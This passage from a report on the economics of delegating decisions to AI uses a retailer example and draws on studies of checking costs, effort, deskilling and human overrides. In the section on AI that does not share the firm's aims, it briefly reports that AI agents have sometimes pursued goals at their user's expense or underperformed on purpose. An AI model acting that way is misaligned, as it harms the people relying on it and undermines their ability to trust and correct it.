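| 1 | 0.36 | Delegate and check | 74% | +0.02 | −0.15 |

The first two buyers are equally good at comparing offers, so without AI the firm would value them equally. With AI, their value to the firm differs by almost 4 units because only one of them is good at finding the AI's errors.

The last two buyers are nearly identical, but one delegates nothing and the other delegates everything. For a given amount of checking, each additional task the buyer delegates brings the same gain or loss, so if delegating one task is even slightly worthwhile, it is best to delegate them all, and otherwise none. The fourth buyer's slightly better checking ability makes the firm worse off, because it is just high enough for the buyer to benefit personally from delegating. In this example, the firm gains only once the buyer's ability reaches about 0.39.

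A better AI can have the same effect. Take a buyer for whom the task takes 1 unit of effort and who can hardly check the AI's work. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, the buyer does the task personally and succeeds 75% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, the buyer delegates without checking, so the chance of success falls to 70% and the firm loses 1 unit. The harm disappears once the AI is almost as good as the buyer.

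The sudden switches depend partly on the model's assumptions. Huang and colleagues show that if delegating becomes more costly as a person does more of it, some employees delegate only part of their work and the change is gradual. They still conclude that rational delegation can hurt the firm.

The paper also fits the model to data from a radiologist who read 38 cases both with and without AI. A case counted as correct only if all 14 diagnoses matched the experts'. The radiologist got 17 cases right alone and 15 with the AI, but took about a third less time with it. The AI alone got 14 right. The two-case difference between the radiologist's scores could easily be chance, and the paper presents the exercise as an illustration, not a test.

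The retailer could respond by raising the buyer's stake in success. For the first buyer in the table, that stake would have to rise from 14 units to more than 20 before doing the task personally became the better choice. A bonus of 6 units for each success would cost the retailer 4.5 units on average to recover a loss of 2, unless it also lowered basic pay. It may be cheaper to make the AI's work easier to check. For example, ordinary software could place each figure in the AI's comparison next to the line of the supplier's offer it came from.

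### Whether checking becomes the scarce input

In the refund table, checking accounts for 87% of the cost when someone reviews every decision. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect checking to take a growing share of costs across the economy. They argue that computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and on how long the consequences take to appear. What AI agents can do therefore grows faster than what people can afford to check, and checking limits how much useful work firms get from AI.

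The two costs give four kinds of work. The retailer's examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Kind of work | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Matching invoices to deliveries |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Choosing a dairy for its long-term reliability |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Arranging a shop window |
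| Pure tacit | No | No | Calming a dispute among a shop's staff |

On this account, people adopted AI first for chat, images and short pieces of code because they could judge the results in seconds. Longer tasks are dangerous because competition pushes firms to use AI whose work they cannot verify. A firm that does so keeps the savings, while other people may bear part of the risk. The refund calculation, for example, includes the retailer's $30 loss but not the time and money a customer can lose when the AI wrongly refuses a refund. The retailer has no financial reason to include the customer's losses in its threshold.

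Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of capable checkers to shrink, because workers lose early-career practice, as Ide also describes, and because experienced staff turn what they know into training data for the systems that will replace them.

The strongest objection is that AI can also do the checking, which would make checking cheaper. If a second AI caught 70% of refund errors for two cents a review, checking would be worthwhile if an error cost more than $1.43, and the retailer could check every refund.

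They reply that AI systems share blind spots, so using one to verify another produces false confidence. Suppose the retailer adds two AI checkers, each of which catches 90% of the errors that testers plant. If the two miss errors independently, they reduce the error rate from 2% to 0.02%, or about one wrong refund a day. But if all three systems misread the returns policy in the same way, and that misreading causes 30% of the original errors, about 25 wrong refunds a day get through. A third or fourth checker with the same misreading would not catch the errors it causes.

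Even so, the checkers cut errors from 80 a day to 25, which saves about $1,660 a day for $160 of checking. The objection therefore holds for most of the refund work, where human time is a weaker limit than the theory suggests. People still need to find the mistakes that the systems share, but the daily sample of 100 refunds may be enough for that.

Cheap AI checkers do not help a retailer judge a dairy's long-term reliability, because nobody can verify it when the contract is signed. To manage that risk, the retailer would do better to sign a shorter contract or keep a second supplier than to pay for another review.

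### The value people place on deciding

Even if a firm gets all of these calculations right, its managers may not delegate, possibly because they value the right to decide for its own sake, beyond any better results they expect from keeping it.

In 2014 the economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz published an experiment that separated the two motives. Participants stated how much effort another player would have to put into a project before they would hand over the decision about it. At that level of effort, keeping the decision and handing it over should have been equally attractive. The researchers then presented the two options as lotteries, with unchanged odds and payouts, and asked participants what each was worth. Most valued the lottery that came from handing over the decision more highly, so they had been giving up money to stay in control.

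In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp measured how much people value making a choice themselves, apart from any practical benefit of choosing. A majority valued it, but a substantial minority preferred not to choose.

People who refuse to use an AI may object to losing the decision more than to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, tested this in two laboratory experiments with real payments, one about hiring and one about forecasting. They asked each participant separately about delegating to an AI and to a person. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that the delegate performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. More evidence of the AI's accuracy may therefore do little to persuade people who object to losing the decision.

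Founders of young companies show a similar gap between what they believe AI can do and what they are willing to delegate to it. For a Harvard Business School working paper of June 2026, Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning surveyed 199 founders of North American technology startups. They asked how often AI could handle customer-service inquiries as well as a skilled person, and how likely the founders would be to delegate that work. On average, the likelihood of delegating it was 74.2% to people working with AI, 42.2% to people alone and 39.3% to AI alone.

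Colaiacovo and Koning also randomly showed the founders either optimistic or pessimistic information about AI's performance. Compared with the pessimistic version, the optimistic one raised founders' estimates of what AI could handle by about 5 percentage points and their willingness to delegate to AI alone by about 4. But founders with the same opinion of AI's ability still differed widely in their willingness to delegate. The survey can't show how much of that difference comes from a preference for control, because founders might also worry about angry customers or about who would fix a mistake. Founders may also act differently in their firms than they said they would in the survey.

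Members of the public seem to want a similar mixture. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, asking for their views on 45 possible uses in daily life and work. In their written answers, many were happy for the AI to carry out most of a task but wanted to keep oversight or the final say. People who expected automation to make an activity less fulfilling wanted that activity automated less.

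A manager's enjoyment of deciding matters to the retailer if it has to pay for taking the decision away. The AI's stock orders cost $20 a week less per shop than the manager's. If losing the decision led managers to ask for $25 a week more in pay, or to resign more often at a similar cost, the retailer should leave the ordering with them. Managers who dislike ordering might be glad to give it up, so the retailer could let each manager choose.

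The reactions of people outside the firm can also add to the cost of delegating. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) reports a lending game in which borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated the decision to lend, and the drop was larger when the delegate was an algorithm rather than a person. Borrowers attributed this to the lender's apparent lack of effort and involvement. Yet lenders were more willing to delegate to the algorithm than to a person. A dairy that has dealt only with the retailer's AI might similarly feel less obliged to keep delivering during a shortage, and reviewing the contract more carefully would not prevent that.

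## How giving an AI authority changes the effort people make

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model implies that shop managers who no longer place stock orders have less reason to learn what their customers want. A comparison of people and AI agents that treats what each knows as fixed will leave out this loss.

Economists first worked out this effect for a boss and a subordinate. A later version of the analysis puts an AI in the boss's place and implies that a firm can sometimes earn more by leaving a decision to a person, even when the AI would decide better.

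### Initiative and control between two people

Aghion and Tirole's model has a boss, a subordinate and a choice among projects. At the retailer, the boss could be the purchasing director, the subordinate could be a buyer, and the projects could be the dairies offering to supply milk.

1. The firm gives formal authority over the choice to either the director or the buyer.
2. At least three dairies make offers, and at first they all look alike. Some would be so bad that neither person would pick one without knowing more. Signing with nobody is worth zero to both.
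3. The director and the buyer each investigate. The director learns what every dairy is worth with probability *E*, and otherwise learns nothing. The buyer learns it with probability *e*. Raising either probability takes effort, and each further increase takes more effort than the last.
4. Whoever lacks authority tells the other as much of what they have learned as they choose.
5. Whoever has authority picks a dairy or none.

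The firm earns a profit of *B* from signing with its best dairy, and the buyer gets a private benefit of *b*, such as less paperwork, if the firm signs with the buyer's favourite. The firm earns *αB* from the buyer's favourite, and the buyer gets *βb* from the firm's best dairy. Aghion and Tirole call *α* and *β* congruence parameters. Both are above 0 and at most 1, and when both equal 1 the two sides' interests coincide.

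When the director has authority and has learned the payoffs, the director picks the firm's best dairy, whatever the buyer proposes. Otherwise the director approves the buyer's favourite, because *αB* is better than nothing. The buyer's effort therefore matters only when the director has learned nothing, and a small increase in *e* brings the buyer (1 − *E*)*b* per unit.

If the buyer has authority, the buyer's effort matters whether or not the director has a suggestion. An informed buyer picks their favourite, worth *b*, while an uninformed one has to accept the director's suggestion, worth *βb*, or sign with nobody if the director has none. Each unit of effort therefore brings the buyer (1 − *βE*)*b*. With *E* at 0.4, *β* at 0.5 and *b* at 1, that is 0.8, compared with 0.6 when the director decides, so the buyer investigates more.

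In exchange for this initiative, the firm loses control. When both people know the payoffs, the firm earns *αB* instead of *B*. The director also investigates less after delegating, because the buyer will use the director's findings only when the buyer has no findings of their own.

More supervision can therefore raise or lower profit. A director with more time would investigate more and reject more unsuitable dairies, but the buyer would expect to be overruled more often and so would investigate less.

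This loss of initiative arises only where somebody has to discover a good option. Aghion and Tirole contrast it with ordinary monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement, and more checking makes people behave better. At the retailer, choosing a dairy is mostly discovery and applying the returns policy is mostly compliance, so the firm should worry more about lost initiative over contracts than over refunds.

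Authority can also serve as compensation. Leaving effort aside, the firm loses *B*(1 − *α*) when the employee's preferred option is chosen, and the employee loses *b*(1 − *β*) when the firm's is chosen. The firm should first delegate the decisions where its own loss is small relative to the employee's.

### An AI in the boss's place

Athey and colleagues keep this structure but replace the boss's investigation with an AI. With probability *E*, which measures its reliability, the AI learns what every option is worth, without any effort, and can identify the best one for the firm. Otherwise it has nothing to recommend. The firm gives authority to either the AI or an employee. The employee then decides how much effort to make, and whichever lacks authority reports to the other before the decision.

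| | Employee has authority | AI has authority |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's expected profit | *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB* | *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* |
| Employee's expected benefit | *eb* + (1 − *e*)*Eβb* − *g*(*e*) | *Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*(*e*) |
| Employee's best effort | *g*′(*e*) = (1 − *βE*)*b* | *g*′(*e*) = (1 − *E*)*b* |

*g*(*e*) is the cost of effort to the employee, and *g*′(*e*) is the cost of a small increase in effort. The first-order conditions in the last row follow from the row above, because the employee raises *e* until the cost of a further increase equals its benefit.

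An employee who has authority can always use what they find. When the AI has authority, the employee's discovery makes no difference if the AI has also learned the payoffs, because the AI then picks the firm's best option. Since *β* is at most 1, (1 − *E*)*b* is never larger than (1 − *βE*)*b*, so effort is never higher under AI authority. Effort also falls as the AI improves, whoever has authority, because an employee who finds nothing can more often rely on the AI. Athey and colleagues describe the danger as people "falling asleep at the wheel".

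### What the firm earns under each arrangement

Suppose *B* and *b* are both 1, *β* is 0.5, and effort costs *e*²/2, so *g*′(*e*) = *e*. The employee's effort is then 1 − 0.5*E* with authority and 1 − *E* without it. With no AI, effort is 1, so the employee always finds a good option and the firm earns *α*.

| *α* | AI's reliability | Effort, employee decides | Effort, AI decides | Profit, no AI | Profit, employee decides | Profit, AI decides |
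|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

These figures come from the first-order conditions. The working paper also gives a formula for cost functions of this type, but the formula inverts the ratio of the two efforts and so does not follow from those conditions.

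In the first row, a weak AI makes the firm worse off even though it is free and never gives bad advice. The employee relies on it too much and makes less effort, and the AI finds the best option too rarely to make up for that. If signing with the best dairy is worth $50,000 more to the retailer than signing no contract, moving authority from the buyer to this AI costs the retailer $3,450 per contract, or $414,000 a year across 120 contracts.

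Raising the AI's reliability from 0.3 to 0.6 barely benefits the firm, because people's effort falls enough to offset nearly all of the improvement. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) finds a similar effect in a different model, where effort can also collapse suddenly once the AI is reliable enough for people to trust it.

With *α* at 0.9, AI authority is better for the firm than employee authority once the AI's reliability exceeds 0.875, and better than having no AI once it exceeds about 0.89. With *α* at 0.6, even an AI with a reliability of 0.3 gives the firm 0.59 under AI authority, compared with 0.56 under employee authority, because much of the employee's extra effort goes into finding options that suit the employee. The firm would do slightly better, at 0.60, without the AI.

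In the example, the firm never does best by having the employee decide with the AI as an adviser. This arrangement beats having no AI only when *E* is at least *α*, and then giving the AI authority is better still. An adviser adds little because the employee alone always finds a good option. If effort costs twice as much, the employee alone succeeds only half the time. At *α* = 0.9 and *E* = 0.3, the firm then earns 0.45 without the AI, 0.52 if the AI decides and 0.56 if the employee decides with the AI's help. So a firm should find out how often its staff succeed without an AI before it concludes that a weak one will do harm.

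### Four types of AI

Athey and colleagues classify AI systems by who has authority and by whether the firm would benefit from a more reliable or less biased AI.

| Type | Who has authority | Does the firm want a better AI? | When it suits the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | AI | Yes | The AI is highly reliable and has little bias |
| Unreliable | AI | No | Staff have different aims, but their effort is still useful and responds strongly |
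| Augmentation | Person | Yes | The AI is fairly weak, and staff share the firm's aims and keep working |
| Antagonistic | Person | No | The AI is fairly weak, and staff share the firm's aims but slacken easily |

An "unreliable" AI is one the firm deliberately leaves less capable than it could be, so that employees still have a reason to look for good options when the AI finds none. An "antagonistic" AI tends to choose options that employees dislike, which motivates them to find something better before its choice takes effect. In the example where effort is harder for the employee, suppose the AI's choices are just as good for the firm but worth nothing to the employee. The employee's effort then rises from 0.43 to 0.50, and the firm's profit rises from 0.56 to 0.60.

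Miller (2020) reports an example from Athey about hiring managers who prefer applicants like themselves. If the managers have the final say, an unbiased AI may prompt them to read every application to make a case for their favourites. If the AI can overrule them, the firm gets less biased hiring but less motivated managers.

The first two reasons for using a worse AI depend on how people react, but in the model, employees never leave, even though an AI that makes choices they dislike would give them a reason to. A firm that deliberately weakened its AI would also get worse decisions whenever staff failed to make up for it. The taxonomy is more useful as a warning to test the AI together with the people who will use it than as a reason to choose a worse one.

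### The recruiter experiment

There is little direct evidence on how giving an AI authority affects people's effort. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on workplace design and found only 14 on how decision authority is allocated. The main experiments on effort vary whether people see an AI's advice, or how good that advice is, and mostly leave the decision with the person. They can show whether AI reduces effort, but not how much more effort would fall if the AI had authority.

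The best-known experiment, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), predates the current generation of AI. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview. The job required mathematical ability, and the applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters received a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

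Some recruiters worked alone. The others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and the instructions told them how accurate their AI was. The first 12 applications were practice. The results below are approximate, cover the other 32 applications, and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| Help received | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
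|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 20 |
| AI right 75% of the time | 75% | 30 |
| AI right 85% of the time | 74% | 19 |
| AI right over 99% of the time | 85% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concluded that the better of the two imperfect AI systems made recruiters less attentive, but the time figures suggest something slightly different. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while the 75% AI made recruiters work longer. How often recruiters clicked to read more of an application did not differ clearly between the two groups.

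The difference in correct decisions could also easily have been due to chance. The 75% AI did better on a second measure, which factored in the recruiters' confidence, but the difference was only marginally significant. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of its advantage.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85% AI would have done much better without the recruiters, who reduced its accuracy to 74%. The instructions also differed in more than the percentage. For example, they said that one AI had performed "well" and the other "very well", which may have affected how hard people worked. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people work harder when they expect an AI to be wrong more often, but poor evidence that a firm should choose the less accurate AI.

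### Effort while the AI is available

A larger experiment measured both the fall in effort and the harm it did. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) paid American adults to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with a bonus for each correct answer. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true. In the first stage, 1,501 people saw this estimate for every statement. They spent about 40% less time on statements rated certain to be true than on statements rated 50% likely to be true.

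In the second stage, new participants each judged some statements with the AI's estimate and others without it. Seeing the estimate reduced the share of statements for which they consulted outside sources from 69% to 63%, but their accuracy still rose from 68.9% to 72.3% because the information more than made up for the reduced effort.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how good people's own judgement was, apart from what the AI told them. On average, reduced effort barely affected it, but for statements that the AI rated as probably false, the chance that a person's own judgement was right fell by nearly 3 percentage points. Overall, participants lost more accuracy by overrating their own judgement than by working less.

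These results count against making an AI's estimates vaguer to keep people alert. When people had to make every decision, no policy worked better than showing them the AI's full estimate, although reducing it to three levels worked equally well. The participants were amateurs checking facts for a small bonus, and a buyer with twenty years of experience might have more to lose by working less.

Surveys of workers find a similar association between AI and effort. *Vibe Coding* (2026) summarises a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues. Those more confident in AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own skills reported more. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cautions that such surveys do not establish that anyone's skills have declined. People might reasonably think less about work that the AI does well,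 or use AI most for work that needs little thought.

### Skill after the AI is gone

Reduced effort does more harm if people also become worse at the work. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), participants solved fraction problems, some of them with GPT-5 available. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

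Part of that gap may have come from how the researchers excluded weak participants, since people with the AI could pass the required number of problems without being able to do fractions. A second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, tested participants beforehand to prevent this. The gap in solved problems shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%. However, participants chose how to use the AI, so this difference may reflect existing differences between the groups.

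The sessions in Liu and colleagues' study lasted about 15 minutes, and participants earned the same whatever they solved. The study therefore shows how quickly people can get used to having answers, but not what happens to an employee over a year. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a trial closer to work, in which Shen and Tamkin had 52 novice software engineers do programming tasks with or without AI. Those with AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and did not finish significantly faster.

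The most cited evidence from a real workplace concerns colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after. The study did not assign examinations at random, so the mix of patients or the season might explain some of the fall.

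A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
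| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first period to the last in either group. Their estimate for the experienced doctors is uncertain enough to allow a moderate decline, but not one as large as the Polish estimate. The two studies counted different kinds of growth, so they are not perfectly comparable. Together they suggest that doctors do not inevitably lose skill after using AI, and that a firm should measure its own staff's skill before assuming it will decline.

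Which skills people lose may matter more than how much they lose. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises research finding that automation left airline pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but made them worse at diagnosing a failure and deciding what to do next. After two years of AI ordering, a manager at the retailer might still be able to fill in an order form but be slow to notice that a sales forecast makes no sense. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some junior recruiters feared that they could no longer do parts of their job without AI, which is a reason to worry about regional managers who have only ever hired with an AI's help.

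### When the AI does not share the firm's aims

In Athey and colleagues' basic model, the AI always picks what is best for the firm when it knows the payoffs. Real AI agents sometimes choose otherwise, as the measurements of the objective gap showed. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) adds that agents have sometimes pursued a goal at their user's expense or performed below their real ability.

A small gap between the value of the AI's choices and that of the firm's best option can change which arrangement is best. Suppose the AI's choices are worth only 80% of the best option and the rest of the table stays the same. At *α* = 0.9 and a reliability of 0.95, AI authority brings 0.76, employee authority 0.83 and no AI 0.90. For AI authority to beat having no AI, the AI's choices would have to be worth more than about 95% of the best option. Athey and colleagues consider a biased AI mainly as something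 a firm might choose to motivate staff.

The model also assumes that an AI either has full information about payoffs or makes no recommendation. An AI without data on Friday's road closure will still write an order, and if it has authority, nobody will ask the manager. The manager's effort is then worth even less than the model implies, because the AI never leaves the decision to the manager. The retailer can restore some of the motivation by letting managers enter facts that the AI must take into account, and then showing them how each fact changed the order.

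### When pay can restore effort

In both models, the employee's pay does not depend on the result. Aghion and Tirole also consider a version in which it does, and profit sharing then makes the employee care more about finding a profitable project. But profit sharing can be expensive for the firm. With *α* at 0.9 and an AI of reliability 0.3 in charge, giving the employee a tenth of the profit would raise total profit from 0.74 to 0.78, but the firm's share would be only 0.70. The firm would gain only if it could also reduce basic pay.

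Paying for accuracy addresses the narrower problem of whether people think for themselves when an AI has already given an answer. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), like Huang and colleagues' model of checking, assumes that a person may accept an AI's answer to save effort even if the AI is less accurate than they are. Suppose an employee values the saved effort at $1.50 and earns $5 more for being right than for being wrong. Accepting the AI's answer is then rational unless the employee's own accuracy is at least 30 percentage points higher. If being right earns $15 more, the required advantage falls to 10 points.

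The recruiters and the fact-checkers both earned bonuses for accuracy, so modest incentives do not seem to remove the effect of AI on effort. The retailer could pay buyers for how their contracts turn out, but the results would take months. It might do better to reward buyers for finding good suppliers that the AI missed, because it can check that sooner.

### When human effort stops mattering

Keeping authority with a person to motivate them makes sense only while their effort improves the result. In the table, when an AI with a reliability of 0.95 has authority, the employee's effort is 0.05, which adds about 0.002 to the firm's profit. On a dairy contract worth $50,000, that is $113, slightly less than the illustrative $120 cost of having someone review a contract. At about that reliability or higher, the retailer would have no reason to pay a buyer to search alongside the AI.

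Fact-checking is already close to this point. Agarwal and colleagues used their experimental results to estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. With access to the web, it classified 86.4% of the statements correctly by itself. The best division of labour would still give people 13.9% of the statements, but this would improve accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points for GPT-4o on the same sample. If people instead made every decision after seeing the AI's estimate, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

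Human effort may stop mattering sooner for some decisions than for others. A refund with a valid receipt probably needs none now, but having the clerk examine a broken kettle remains useful as long as the AI cannot inspect it. The retailer can test whether a person still helps by comparing the AI alone with the AI plus a person on the same cases, separating those where the AI is confident from those where it is not. Once the person's contribution is worth less than their time, motivating them is no longer a reason to give them authority, though the firm may have other reasons, such as the law on hiring.

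The firm may also need people who can take over when the AI fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that can keep workers involved even though the AI does better, which lowers output now but builds skill for later. If shop managers wrote the stock orders in one week out of ten, the retailer would pay about $20,800 a year more than if the AI wrote them all. If this practice kept the weekly cost of a manager's poor information at $50 instead of letting it rise to $150, it would save $20,000 in each week that managers had to take over in all 200 shops. It would pay for itself if the AI failed for a little over one week a year.

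## Deciding whether people should be able to overrule the AI

A firm that lets its AI make a decision can still let someone override it, which means replacing the AI's choice with their own. For example, a shop manager might see that the AI has ordered 40 crates of milk and change the order to 60. This works only if managers can tell when they know better than the AI, so that they change the order in those cases and otherwise leave it alone.

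This question is about overruling individual orders. The retailer also needs someone who can switch the ordering agent off altogether, and evidence that people override individual orders badly is not a reason to go without one.

### When an override helps

An override gains something when the AI's choice was the worse one and loses something when it was the better one. If people make *n* overrides, the AI's choice was worse in a share *w* of them, correcting a bad choice gains *G* and replacing a good one loses *L*, the right to override is worth

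*n × (w × G − (1 − w) × L)*.

If *G* and *L* are equal, *w* has to be more than a half. Suppose the AI picks the better of two applicants 80% of the time, and a manager overrules it in 20 hires out of 100. If the manager chose those 20 at random, the AI was right in 16 of them, so the overrides make 16 hires worse and 4 better. To break even, the manager has to overrule the AI in cases where it is wrong half the time, which is two and a half times its usual error rate. If the AI is right 95% of the time, that becomes ten times its usual error rate. Like reviews, overrides therefore become harder to justify as the AI improves.

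The formula does not depend on who decides better on average. A manager who would do worse than the AI on most orders can still improve the results by stepping in only when the road outside is closed. A well-informed manager can worsen the results by misjudging how much a fact matters, or by padding every order to keep the shelves full. In each case, the firm sees only that the order was changed.

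### What people did with the right to overrule older algorithms

The best field studies of overrides concern software much simpler than today's AI, but they show how people in real jobs use the right to overrule a machine.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017) studied 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. The firms encouraged recruiters to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred. After the firms introduced the test, new employees stayed about 25% longer, which mattered because the median worker left after 99 days.

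Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a recruiter hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. On average, recruiters made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Among recruiters at the same location with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. The results imply that new employees would stay about 15% longer at a firm where every recruiter's exception rate was at the 10th percentile than at one where every recruiter's was at the 90th.

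Nobody assigned exceptions at random. The data also did not include job offers, so a yellow applicant hired after every green one had declined would look like an exception. But the pattern held where there were at least as many green applicants as people hired. Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants whom a recruiter had passed over and then hired in a later month. Green applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer than the red one. Those passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer, but that estimate is imprecise. Recruiters might have been accepting shorter stays to get faster workers, but output per hour, available for about a quarter of the employees, was no higher under recruiters who made many exceptions.

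Recruiters in the study who overruled often did worse, but this does not show that every exception was a mistake or that a ban would have been best, because recruiters who made few exceptions may have made good ones. The recruiters also rarely supervised the people they hired. A regional manager at the retailer will work with a new shop manager for years, so they have more reason to choose carefully and more chance to learn from mistakes.

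Restaurant inspectors in Boston had access to better predictions than their own but made little use of them. *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial from February and March 2016. Inspectors first ranked the restaurants they intended to visit. The city then gave each of them a randomly ordered list that mixed their own choices with those of two algorithms. One algorithm used the average number of violations at past inspections, and the other used machine learning and added data from the review site Yelp.

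*Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, a later working paper by the same team, found that restaurants only the inspectors had ranked in their top 20 averaged 6.8 violation points, weighted by severity. The algorithms' choices averaged about five points more. The sophisticated algorithm did no better than the simple one, although the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable difference. Yet inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked highly, and fewer than 30% of those that only one of the algorithms had ranked highly.

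The reason inspectors gave most often for overriding the algorithms was distance, but a restaurant from the algorithms' lists was often closer than the one they drove to next. Glaeser and colleagues also did not find that inspectors did significantly better at reaching restaurants that were overdue, popular or had more serious violations. In the published version, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2023) conclude that inspectors overrode the recommendations partly to pursue other objectives, without substantially improving on them. The team also interviewed 55 inspection departments, all of which left inspectors considerable authority.

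Nobody knows what the inspectors would have found in the restaurants they skipped. If they knew which of the algorithms' choices were clean and skipped those, the five-point advantage is an overestimate. The trial also didn't require any inspectors to follow the list, so it can't show how much the city would have gained by taking away their discretion.

Both studies report averages, which can hide overrides worth keeping. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran an experiment at a retailer of car replacement parts. When merchants overrode the retailer's data-driven tool, profitability fell by 5.77% overall. But the overrides raised profitability for products in their growth stage and lowered it for mature and declining ones. This is probably because the tool has little sales history for a new product, while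 a merchant may already have heard mechanics asking for it.

Whether overrides help depends on the person as well as the product. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation when setting bail. Courts can observe pretrial misconduct only among defendants who are released, so the researchers developed a method that accounts for the missing outcomes. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Some evidence suggests that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to striking events.

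We can't learn much about whether people should override an AI from how often they do. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, mentions judges who followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. We can't tell from that figure whether they were correcting the tool's mistakes or rejecting good advice the rest of the time.

### Why people combine the AI's judgement badly with their own

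An experiment with radiologists helps explain why people with useful extra information can still fail to improve on an AI. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the combined judgement of five specialists.

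The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, even though it saw only the X-ray. Seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' readings on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident but did harm when it was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI never saw, did improve the readings, so the radiologists had the kind of extra information that is supposed to justify letting people overrule the AI.

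The radiologists made two mistakes in combining their own judgment with the AI's predictions. They gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the prediction as independent evidence, although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. Counting the same evidence twice can make the AI's help harmful, but giving the AI too little weight cannot do so by itself, because the radiologist's opinion still moves in the right direction.

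Suppose that half of all patients have a condition, and a radiologist who has studied the X-ray and the history puts the chance for one patient at 45%. The AI puts it at 60%. If the radiologist has already taken account of everything the AI saw, the answer should stay at 45%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as new evidence multiplies the two odds:

*(0.45 / 0.55) × (0.60 / 0.40) = 1.23*, which is a probability of 55%.

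The radiologist now reports a condition that, on their own better-informed reading, was probably absent. A regional manager could make the same mistake by treating the AI's high ranking of an applicant as a second opinion when it is based on the same CV the manager has already read. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds, in a theoretical model, that the overlap between what the person and the AI know helps determine whether combining them improves or worsens decisions.

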